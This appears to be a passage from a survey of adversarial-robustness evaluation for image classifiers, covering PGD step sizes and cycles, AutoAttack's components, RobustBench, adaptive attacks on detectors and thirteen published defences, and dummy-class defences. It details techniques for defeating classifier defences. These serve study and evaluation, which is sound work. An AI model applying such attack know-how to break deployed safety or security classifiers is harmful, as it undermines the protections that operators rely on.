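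Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS, a well-established optimiser, stopped without making progress on distilled networks because the gradient had rounded to zero. The same optimiser no longer failed when they used it with their logit objective. Similarly, a more careful solver using the adjoint gradient against DiffPure would have followed a poor direction more precisely. For the guided denoiser, any solver would have been solving the wrong problem until someone included the denoiser in the model under attack.

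Randomised defences are less clear-cut. Averaging over many runs is partly a matter of optimisation, since a method built for noisy objectives would do it automatically, but the attacker must first choose the average as the objective. In the original evaluation of random resizing, the attack optimised over a fixed set of patterns, so even a perfect solution could fail on other patterns.

SPSA is the best evidence that a different optimiser can help, because it broke JPEG compression and PixelDefend without a repaired gradient. It provably converges to the global optimum under suitable conditions, but Uesato and colleagues say those conditions do not hold exactly for their attacks. A solver that guaranteed the global optimum for the whole defence, including its rounding and loops, would have found the adversarial examples in all the deterministic cases. A solver that guaranteed only a stationary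 point, which is a much weaker result, would have missed the quantised pixel.

The model inversion results may be the strongest case for better optimisation. NegLS's gradients outlined eyes, noses and mouths even while the standard attack was failing, so a better search had useful information to follow. But both of Smith and colleagues' new attacks changed the loss and the learning rate together, so the results do not show how much of the extra leakage came from the optimiser and how much from the objective.

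## Attacks run with poor settings, and the standard suites meant to prevent them

An attack with a useful gradient can still miss adversarial examples if its settings are poor. PGD needs a step size, a number of steps, a number of random restarts and a loss to maximise. Each of these choices can change the robust accuracy measured for the same model.

### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known case is a defence for ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* as an addition to adversarial training. During training, the network sees each picture x together with an adversarial version x′ and pays a penalty if the two produce different logits:

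total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · D(z(x), z(x′)).

z(x) is the list of logits for x, D is a distance between two such lists, and λ is the penalty's weight. The proposers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a white-box PGD attack, up from 1.5% for the previous best defence. The attack was targeted and had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, which is large for ImageNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a network trained with logit pairing in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They kept the same threat model and also used PGD, but ran it for many more steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Their plots of the loss around individual pictures suggest why a short attack did so badly. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower close to the picture and the surrounding loss surface bumpier than in an ordinary network, so PGD needed more steps to succeed.

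Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial logit pairing and two related methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The two related methods, which need less computation because they use no adversarial examples in training, made the attacker's optimisation problem harder without providing actual robustness. Adversarial logit pairing did seem to give some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its proposers had claimed. They concluded that a PGD evaluation depends heavily on its settings and can lead to false conclusions about a model.

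A solver with a proper convergence test might have shown the original evaluators that their attack was still making progress when it stopped. It would not necessarily have found the adversarial examples, because a bumpy surface also has many low peaks where a solver can correctly report convergence.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Running PGD for longer does not always help. Suppose an attacker may move each of two pixels by up to 8 brightness levels, and that moving them by a and b gives a margin loss of

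a − (b − 5)² − 7.5.

At a = 8 and b = 5 the loss is 0.5, so the classifier is wrong there. If PGD starts from a = b = 0 with a step size of 2, both pixels rise to 4. Then b overshoots to 6 and keeps alternating between 4 and 6, while a climbs to 8 and the projection holds it there. The loss is −0.5 at a = 8 whether b is 4 or 6, so the attack fails however many steps it takes. With a step size of 1, b lands on 5 and the attack succeeds. Random restarts can also help, because even with a step size of 2, about 71% of random starting points bring b close enough to 5.

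Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) show in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that such loops are common in real evaluations. If PGD returns to a point it has visited before, it computes the same gradient, takes the same step, and repeats the loop for ever. This holds for any deterministic network if the step size is fixed and the attack has no memory of earlier steps. The cycles they observed all lay on the boundary of the allowed set, as in the example. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD entered a two-point cycle after 845 steps for one picture and a four-point cycle after 934 steps for another.

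The method records a short fingerprint of every perturbation and ends the run when one repeats. It gives the same robust accuracy as a full run of 1,000 steps, since the remaining steps could not have changed anything. It removed about nine-tenths of the steps on four of five ImageNet models, but less than 2% on two of four models for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. A repeated perturbation does not show that the picture is robust, because a run from another starting point may succeed.

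The same experiments show that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Among the images that PGD broke, the median number of steps was two or three on every model. On the CIFAR-10 model above, which Carmon and colleagues published in 2019, raising the limit from 500 steps to 1,000 lowered measured accuracy from 62.02% to 62.01%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Moving to a new random start after each cycle brought it to 61.92%. By contrast, extra steps had removed almost all of the robustness claimed for adversarial logit pairing. An attack reported as "PGD with 100 steps" may therefore be close to its full strength on one model and far too short on another.

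### Models trained on one-step attacks

Weak attack settings also cause problems when they are used to train a model. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each training image needs several gradient computations before the network can learn from it. Training on the one-step gradient sign attack is much faster, but partway through, the network's accuracy under a multi-step attack can suddenly fall to almost zero while it continues to resist the one-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

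In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained several networks of the same type on CIFAR-10, using one-step attacks of a different size for each, and tested each network with AutoAttack at the matching ℓ∞ budget.

| Budget | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% |
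| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% | 0.00% |
| 16/255 | 74.61% | 0.00% |

Ordinary accuracy declines smoothly, so it does not reveal the collapse between 4/255 and 8/255, and the one-step attack would not reveal it either. On ImageNet, one-step training left 25.86% accuracy at 4/255 under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, but only 0.08% at 6/255. Starting the one-step attack from a random point during training is a popular repair, but it only delays the collapse to larger perturbations. At 12/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was again zero.

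Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to the shape of the gradient. They measure how widely a gradient g spreads over the pixels with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²,

where ‖g‖₁ and ‖g‖₂ are the sizes of the gradient measured by ℓ1 and ℓ2. If all d entries have the same size, PR₁ equals d. If only one entry differs from zero, PR₁ equals 1. The one-step attack moves every pixel by the full budget whatever the size of its gradient entry, and the cosine of the angle between the attack direction and the gradient is √(PR₁/d). When PR₁ drops to a hundredth of d, the cosine is 0.1 and the two directions are about 84 degrees apart. Most of the attack's movement then goes into pixels that hardly affect the loss.

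In their experiments the ratio fell sharply as the collapse began. This is a correlation, so the falling ratio might be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. They have some further evidence, though. A training method that changes the shape of the one-step attack when the gradient becomes concentrated avoided the collapse in all their tests and kept 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

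The same method has a reported accuracy of 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, about nine points more than under AutoAttack. The networks in the two sets of results had slightly different ordinary accuracy, 81.67% and 79.81%, so not all of the gap comes from the attack. But the gap is still large for an evaluation whose settings many readers would consider thorough.

### The parts of AutoAttack

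By 2020 several groups were trying to develop attacks that needed little or no tuning by the evaluator. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) called existing gradient-based attacks "fast but brittle" and introduced new ones that need almost no tuning. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could evaluate their defences badly, and they wanted a procedure that anyone could run without adjusting it to each new defence.

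Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range of a pixel, and halves the step at certain checkpoints if either of these is true:

- fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the objective;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value found so far has not improved since then.

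With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. If ε is 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and would fall to 1/255 after step 70 if the search made poor progress throughout. After each halving, Auto-PGD returns to the best point it has found. It also uses momentum, adding three-quarters of the new move to a quarter of the previous one. In the two-pixel example, halving the step from 2 to 1 ends the loop. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size according to progress but does not test for convergence, so it stops when its budget runs out even if the loss is still rising.

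The first Auto-PGD attack climbs cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. The second uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let z_y be the right-class logit, and let z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ be the three largest logits in order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong-class logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator, with its minus sign, is the margin loss. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels any common scale. Take a network that gives the logits 5, 3, 1 and −1, with the right class first, and multiply them all by 100:

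| Loss | Original logits | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.145 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero |
| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 | −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 |

Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged. The denominator has to use the third-largest logit because with the second-largest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero and the attack could not use it to make progress.

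A CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) classified 81.30% of pictures correctly without an attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five restarts reduced it to 44.50%. When Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective.

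They also compared step-size rules and losses across 43 models, giving each attack the same budget. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 most often did best among the fixed-step attacks, and is the one shown here. The figures are average robust accuracy, so lower means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
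| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On these models, replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to five points, while the automatic step size lowered it by only one or two. The margin and DLR losses differed more on some individual models than they did on average. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack runs an attack with a targeted form of the DLR loss against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. The targeted loss reduced accuracy more than the untargeted loss in 35 of 36 comparisons outside MNIST, and in one case the difference was more than 12 points.

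The third attack, FAB, works on the other optimisation problem, finding the smallest change that causes a mistake. At each step it treats the boundary between the right class and a target class as flat near the current point and moves towards it. Let h be the right-class logit minus the target's logit. If h were linear, the smallest ℓ∞ change that brings it to zero would have size |h| / ‖∇h‖₁. For a CIFAR-10 picture with h = 2 and gradient entries of average size 0.05, that is 2/153.6, or about 0.013, which is within a budget of 8/255. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both |h| and ‖∇h‖₁ by 100, so FAB does not depend on the logits' scale either, but it does need the gradient to point in a useful direction.

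Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradient. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps a change if the model's scores show that it helps. Unlike SPSA, it does not estimate a gradient from those scores. It runs for 5,000 queries. The three gradient-based attacks use 100 steps per run, and a picture that survives all four attacks has also gone through 1,900 of these steps.

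### Re-evaluating published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 and by more than 30 points in 8. Talluri (2026) exaggerates this result in *AUTO-ART*, writing that the overestimates exceeded 10 points in most cases, when about a quarter did. For the one remaining model, the original paper had used a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts and reported 52.81%, which was 0.03 points below AutoAttack's result. Careful manual testing with a lot of compute could therefore do as well as AutoAttack.

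Six of the CIFAR-10 models show how the four attacks complement each other. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for the models whose lead proposers were Carmon, Mądry, Pang, and the pair Wang and Zhang, and 0.031 for those led by Xiao and Atzmon. All other figures are percentages.

| Model | No attack | Originally reported | All four | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square |
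|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon (2019) | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 |
| Mądry (2018) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 |
| Pang (2020) | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
| Xiao (2020) | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |
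| Atzmon (2019) | 81.30 | 43.17 | 40.22 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 |

For the first two models, the choice among the gradient-based attacks makes little difference. For the Pang model, however, Auto-PGD leaves 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the other loss. The proposers' own attack had already reduced accuracy to 31.4%, so an automatic step size helps little when the loss is poor. For the Xiao model, FAB failed on every picture and the gradient-free attack was the strongest. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable overall, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

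AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy can be checked against proofs on one MNIST model, which was trained to make its robustness provable at ε = 0.3. Its designers proved robustness for 93.32% of the test images, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are only 0.64 points apart, so the original attack-based figure of 96.38% was at least 2.4 points too high. Few models allow this check, and a model designed for easy proofs may also be unusually easy to attack well.

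For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs and dropped the FAB attack, because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the model can make them fail. All nine randomised test cases scored below their published figures, seven by more than 10 points. One fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. It did poorly against the diffusion defence DiffPure, and its fixed objectives can be ineffective against defences that add dummy classes.

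### RobustBench and automatically built ensembles

The RobustBench leaderboard uses a fixed suite of attacks to compare defences from different papers, and by 2022 it included more than 120 models. According to Liu and colleagues, each entry shows the model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate of its accuracy, so the leaderboard can reflect stronger attacks from elsewhere. The second figure matters because designers know in advance which four attacks AutoAttack will run.

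A leaderboard score also covers only one distance metric and one perturbation budget. Talluri cites *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

Croce and Hein chose the four attacks and their lengths by hand. Liu and colleagues automated that choice with AutoAE, which starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of candidate attacks, and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most new training pictures per extra step. Suppose attack A breaks 300 pictures in 50 steps and attack B breaks 350 in 100 steps. AutoAE adds A first because it breaks 6 pictures per step, compared with 3.5 for B. If A missed 200 of the pictures that B breaks, adding B would now break 2 new pictures per step. If a 100-step run of A would break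 only 50 more pictures, or 0.5 per step, AutoAE adds B next.

AutoAE's greedy selection guarantees a success rate at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool of attacks could achieve with the same total number of steps. If the best such ensemble would break 60% of the pictures, AutoAE's must break at least about 38%. The guarantee holds because adding attacks has diminishing returns. An attack added to a larger ensemble never breaks more new pictures than it would if added to a smaller ensemble contained in it, since the larger one may already break some of the same pictures.

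This guarantee is relative to the best ensemble that can be built from the attacks in AutoAE's pool, so it does not limit how many adversarial examples AutoAE can miss. If a defence masks its gradient so well that every attack in the pool fails, the best possible ensemble has a success rate of zero, and AutoAE can meet the 63% guarantee without finding any adversarial examples. The guarantee also applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. On the 45 leaderboard defences they tested, the two ensembles matched or beat existing ones in all but one case. This is good evidence that the ensembles also work on similar defences, although the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

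Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, automated a different part of the attack, the update rule. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps, to take the gradient at each step and output the direction in which to change the picture. To help it work on unseen defences, they repeatedly split the training defences into two groups and rewarded updates learned on one group that also worked on the other. Combined with better starting points, the learned attack measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 12 adversarially trained models in the study. It is still a heuristic attack and depends on the gradient as much as PGD does, but its results show that AutoAttack had missed some adversarial examples even on models whose gradients were informative.

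### Whether Auto-PGD beats a fixed step size

In 2020 the evidence favoured the automatic step size. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models, and it did about as well with the other losses. Many of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where a very large fixed step of 2ε worked best.

Doldo and colleagues dispute this. On seven models from RobustBench, they compared AutoAttack's own implementation of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, using 500 steps per image and five random restarts, with plain PGD at a fixed step of ε/4, using up to 500 steps and stopping early when a cycle appeared. Plain PGD reduced accuracy further on five of the seven models, by a tiny margin on one and by about 7 to 11 points on the other four. They also object that the original comparison understated the strength of fixed-step PGD, which could have used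 the steps it wasted in cycles for more restarts.

Doldo and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. They report 69.35% accuracy for the Carmon model under Auto-PGD, whereas Croce and Hein had reported 61.74% for the same model, loss and budget ε, with only 100 steps and no restarts. More steps and restarts should not make the attack 7.6 points weaker, especially since Auto-PGD reached a higher loss with more steps in the 2020 tests. Doldo and colleagues do not explain the difference, which seems at least as likely to come from how the two teams ran the attack as from a real weakness in Auto-PGD. The model's accuracy under fixed-step PGD was 62.02% in the 2025 tests, so if the older Auto-PGD figure is right, the two attacks are almost equally strong against it.

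The dispute matters less to someone who runs both and keeps the worst result for each image. Doldo and colleagues suggest running PGD with cycle detection first, then running slower attacks only on the images PGD fails to break. On four of five ImageNet models, PGD alone came within one point of the leaderboard's figure. On CIFAR-100 the gap was as large as seven points, so the slower attacks would still have broken many images that PGD missed.

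## Attacks that optimise the wrong objective

An attack can follow a useful gradient with sensible settings and still fail, because the loss it maximises does not measure success against the defence. This can happen even with an ordinary classifier and cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the right class. Suppose one perturbation of a cat picture lowers p to 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 evenly over nine wrong classes. Each wrong class gets about 0.08, so the classifier still outputs "cat", and the loss is 1.20. Another perturbation leaves p at 0.45 but raises the probability of "dog" to 0.50. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. Even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would therefore choose the first picture over the second.

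*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) calls a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One way to make this precise is to require that every allowed image that fools the defence has a higher loss than every allowed image that does not. The image with the highest loss is then an adversarial example whenever one exists. The margin loss meets this requirement for an ordinary classifier because it is above zero exactly when the classifier is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues argue that without consistency, an attack may fail even if its optimiser always finds the highest loss.

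A consistent loss can still be hard to optimise. For the quantised pixel discussed earlier, the margin loss is above zero only where the classifier fails, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker needs a loss that is both consistent and easy to optimise, which can be difficult to find for defences made of several parts.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. An image has to fool both the classifier and the detector to beat such a defence, so an attack that targets only the classifier optimises the wrong objective.

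Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first assumed an attacker who does not know that the detector exists, but who uses their own logit-based attack from the year before, which was stronger than the attacks some of the proposers had used. Six of the ten detectors proved much less effective than people had believed. One of the six, a small network that takes the classifier's inner-layer values as input, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simpler attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector flags a picture whose inner-layer values are unlike those of training pictures with the same label. On CIFAR-10, it scored the adversarial example as more typical than the original picture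 80% of the time.

Some detectors did hold up until the attacker knew about them. A separate network trained to tell ordinary MNIST digits from adversarial ones caught 98% of the examples from the unaware attack. Let D(x) be this network's output, which is positive when it judges x to be adversarial, and let z₁, …, z_N be the classifier's logits. Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into a single classifier G with one extra class:

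G_i(x) = z_i(x) for i ≤ N,

G_{N+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max_j z_j(x).

Suppose the largest logit is 6 and belongs to the digit 7. If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 9, which is higher than 6, so the defence rejects the picture. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class scores only 3 and G outputs 7. As long as the largest logit is positive, G outputs 7 exactly when the classifier outputs 7 and the detector accepts the picture. An ordinary attack on G succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected network.

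Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others. This matters because the attack uses one constant to balance the size of the change against the loss, and no constant works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with a detector that runs the classifier 30 times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejects pictures whose outputs vary too much. They built a combined classifier as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The combined classifier gave the right output for every picture, but its variability score came from probabilities instead of logits, so gradient descent made poor progress and they had to switch to a different objective. A better optimiser might have made the first objective work, but it could not have fixed an attack that left out the detector.

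Informed attacks beat all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detector based on typical inner-layer values was among the more useful on MNIST, where it raised the average change needed for an attack from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, no detector forced the attacker to make visible changes.

Many of these detectors had learned patterns specific to particular attacks. One worked on MNIST because common attacks altered pixels near the border, which are almost always black in ordinary digits. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing those pixels.

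### Thirteen defences and their adaptive evaluations

An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with such attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether these defences were robust.

They picked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a clear idea. If two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They report on every defence they picked, so they did not drop any that survived, but the thirteen were chosen for variety and are not a random sample of the field. All thirteen were much less robust than claimed, and the attacks needed only well-known techniques.

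Their general advice is to keep an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, because simple attacks are easier to debug. They also draw six more specific lessons:

| Lesson | Defences that illustrate it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any pre-processing | 7 |
| Find the parts of the defence that matter and target those | 6 |
| Change the objective to make the attack simpler | 6 |
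| Make sure that the loss is consistent | 5 |
| Try different optimisers and settings | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

**k-Winners-Take-All** is designed to mask gradients. It replaces the network's ReLU units with layers that keep only their k largest values and set the rest to zero. In the networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested, k was a tenth of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image alters which values are among the largest, so the output changes abruptly. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the defence's proposers claimed 13.1% accuracy for a normally trained network and 50.0% with adversarial training.

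The defence's proposers had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. They had also tried a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of attack that doesn't use the network's own gradient. Transfer attacks are often weak, because two separately trained networks can differ greatly in their internals. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss and found that it stayed roughly constant over very small distances and then jumped, so the gradient at any point described only the small, nearly flat region around it.

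Their attack estimated the average slope around the picture from 20,000 random perturbations. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training does far better without k-Winners-Take-All, so the defence had made it worse. This was probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding. The problem here was the search for adversarial examples, since the loss was adequate.

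**The Odds are Odd.** In this detector the objective was the problem. The defence adds random noise η to a picture and checks how the logits respond, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. If y is the class that the classifier predicts and i is another class, the detector computes

E[z_i(x+η) − z_y(x+η)] + [z_y(x) − z_i(x)]

and rejects the picture if this score is above a threshold for any i. The first part is large when noise tends to change the answer to i. The second is large when the classifier is very confident without noise.

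An ordinary dog picture might have logits of 8 for dog and 2 for cat, which average 7.5 and 2.5 under noise. Its score is the amount by which noise shrinks the gap between the logits, 6 − 5 = 1. PGD might turn a cat picture into a very confident "dog", with logits of 20 and 5 that average 12 and 8 under noise. Its score is 15 − 4 = 11, so a threshold of 3 accepts the ordinary dog picture and rejects the adversarial one.

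The proposers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tried PGD with its gradient averaged over the noise, but this reduces only the first part of the score. PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence, which makes the second part large. Attacks that seek the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that the first part is large instead.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the objective. They chose an ordinary picture x_t from another class and made the altered picture x′ imitate its logits:

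minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖² over x′.

This makes the classifier about as confident as it would be in an ordinary picture. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects ordinary pictures. The same averaging had achieved little when the proposers combined it with PGD's usual loss.

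**ME-Net with adversarial training.** ME-Net randomly deletes a large fraction of an image's pixels and reconstructs them from the rest before classification. Because the reconstruction is not differentiable, the original evaluation used BPDA, with the identity function replacing the reconstruction when computing gradients. It used several random restarts but, unlike EOT, did not average the gradient over different deletions at each step.

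When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained version kept 50% accuracy and the normally trained version 35%, in line with the published results. Averaging each gradient over 40 random deletions lowered these figures to 32% and 15%. The same network design keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net reduced its robustness. As with k-Winners-Take-All, the adversarial training probably used too weak an attack.

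ME-Net had limited success. Its classifier, trained normally on the reconstructed images, still kept about 10% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it on its own, which is unusual for a network trained without adversarial examples.

The proposers' evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training may be the clearest case of an inconsistent loss. Tramèr and colleagues thought the proposers had done everything right, and at first expected the defence to withstand attack. The defence trains one detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and the defence accepts the picture only if that class's detector gives it a high enough score. The proposers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score given by any wrong class's detector.

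Suppose an attack has made the classifier label a picture "dog". The dog detector gives the picture a score of −1, the truck detector gives it 2, and the defence rejects the picture if the detector for the predicted class scores it below 0. The attack can increase its loss by 3 by raising the truck score from 2 to 5, but the defence still rejects the picture because it checks only the dog score. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, first making the classifier predict that class and then raising the matching detector's score. With thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary pictures, their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 30% to 11%.

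A second version has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector scores highest. The loss in the original evaluation could rise when every detector's score rose by the same amount, which leaves the answer unchanged. A corrected loss reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. Some of the drop may come from extra computation, since the new attack ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes. But using 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so a better search would probably have found little more.

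### Which of these failures a better optimiser would have prevented

The thirteen cases differ a good deal in this respect. Four more defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget, show the range:

| Defence | How it works | Budget | Claimed | Re-measured | Problem with the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | Averages networks trained to disagree about wrong classes | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and steps that were too small |
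| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers whose outputs spell a code for each class | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% | Rounding errors in the gradient |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Picks the class whose fixed target point is closest to the network's output | 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% | Cross-entropy applied to logits that were about 200 apart |
| Mixup inference | Averages the logits for mixtures of the picture with other pictures | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaging the results of failed attacks instead of the gradients |

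The evaluation of the ensemble diversity defence would have benefited most from a solver with a proper convergence test. Tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Repeated runs and a very different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images. The original evaluation had used three similar gradient attacks with ten steps each, so their agreement was weak evidence of robustness.

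The same solver would not have helped with *The Odds are Odd* or asymmetrical adversarial training. Even if it had found the global maximum of PGD's usual loss or the proposers' own loss, the defence could still have rejected the resulting image. For the Max-Mahalanobis defence, the solution was again to write a different loss, which moved the network's output directly towards each wrong class's target point.

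An attack can still succeed with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, one of the thirteen defences, takes a majority vote among three networks that use different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities because it was simple, although they knew that this average can rise when only one network's prediction has changed. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

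An attacker can also sometimes evade a detector without using a loss term for it. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) rejects a picture if noise changes the classifier's output too much, which catches pictures too close to the decision boundary, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label, which catches pictures too far from it. The paper's own adaptive attack added up four loss terms and was unlikely to satisfy all of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial example with PGD, then used a binary search along the straight line back to the original picture to look for a point that passes both tests.

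### Defences that add dummy classes

A newer family of defences causes problems for standard attacks by changing what counts as a mistake. In 2024, Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed DUCAT to avoid the loss of ordinary accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training. It gives a network two outputs for every class, an ordinary one and a dummy. During training, the network learns to label an ordinary cat picture "cat" and an adversarial one "dummy cat". In use, the model treats both outputs as "cat".

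Suppose a cat picture has logits of 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 3 for spare cat, and that the spare-dog logit stays low throughout. An attack lowers the cat logit to 4 and raises dog to 2 and spare cat to 6. Standard attacks treat "spare cat" as a wrong class, so the margin loss rises from 3 − 5 = −2 to 6 − 4 = 2 and the attack is recorded as a success. But the defence maps "spare cat" to "cat", so its final answer is still correct.

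Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, write down the condition that an attacker actually has to meet. With K classes, let z_y be the logit of the true class and z_{y+K} that of its dummy. The attack succeeds when

max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of z_i > max(z_y, z_{y+K}).

In the example, the left side minus the right side is −4 both at the start (1 − 5) and at the end (2 − 6), so the attack has made no progress. A perfect optimiser of the usual margin loss might do no better, because the network's training makes the dummy class the easiest one to raise.

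Their attack, DAWA, lowers both of the true class's logits together. It adds a cross-entropy loss for the true class, with weight α, to one for the dummy, with weight 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K}))).

With c = 2, close to the best value in one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the cat loss has a weight of 0.98 at the start of the example. If the spare-cat logit rises to 6 and the cat logit falls to 4, almost all the weight moves to the spare cat. Yu and colleagues found that this gradual change made a stronger attack than switching abruptly to whichever logit is larger, although the abrupt switch would match the success condition more closely.

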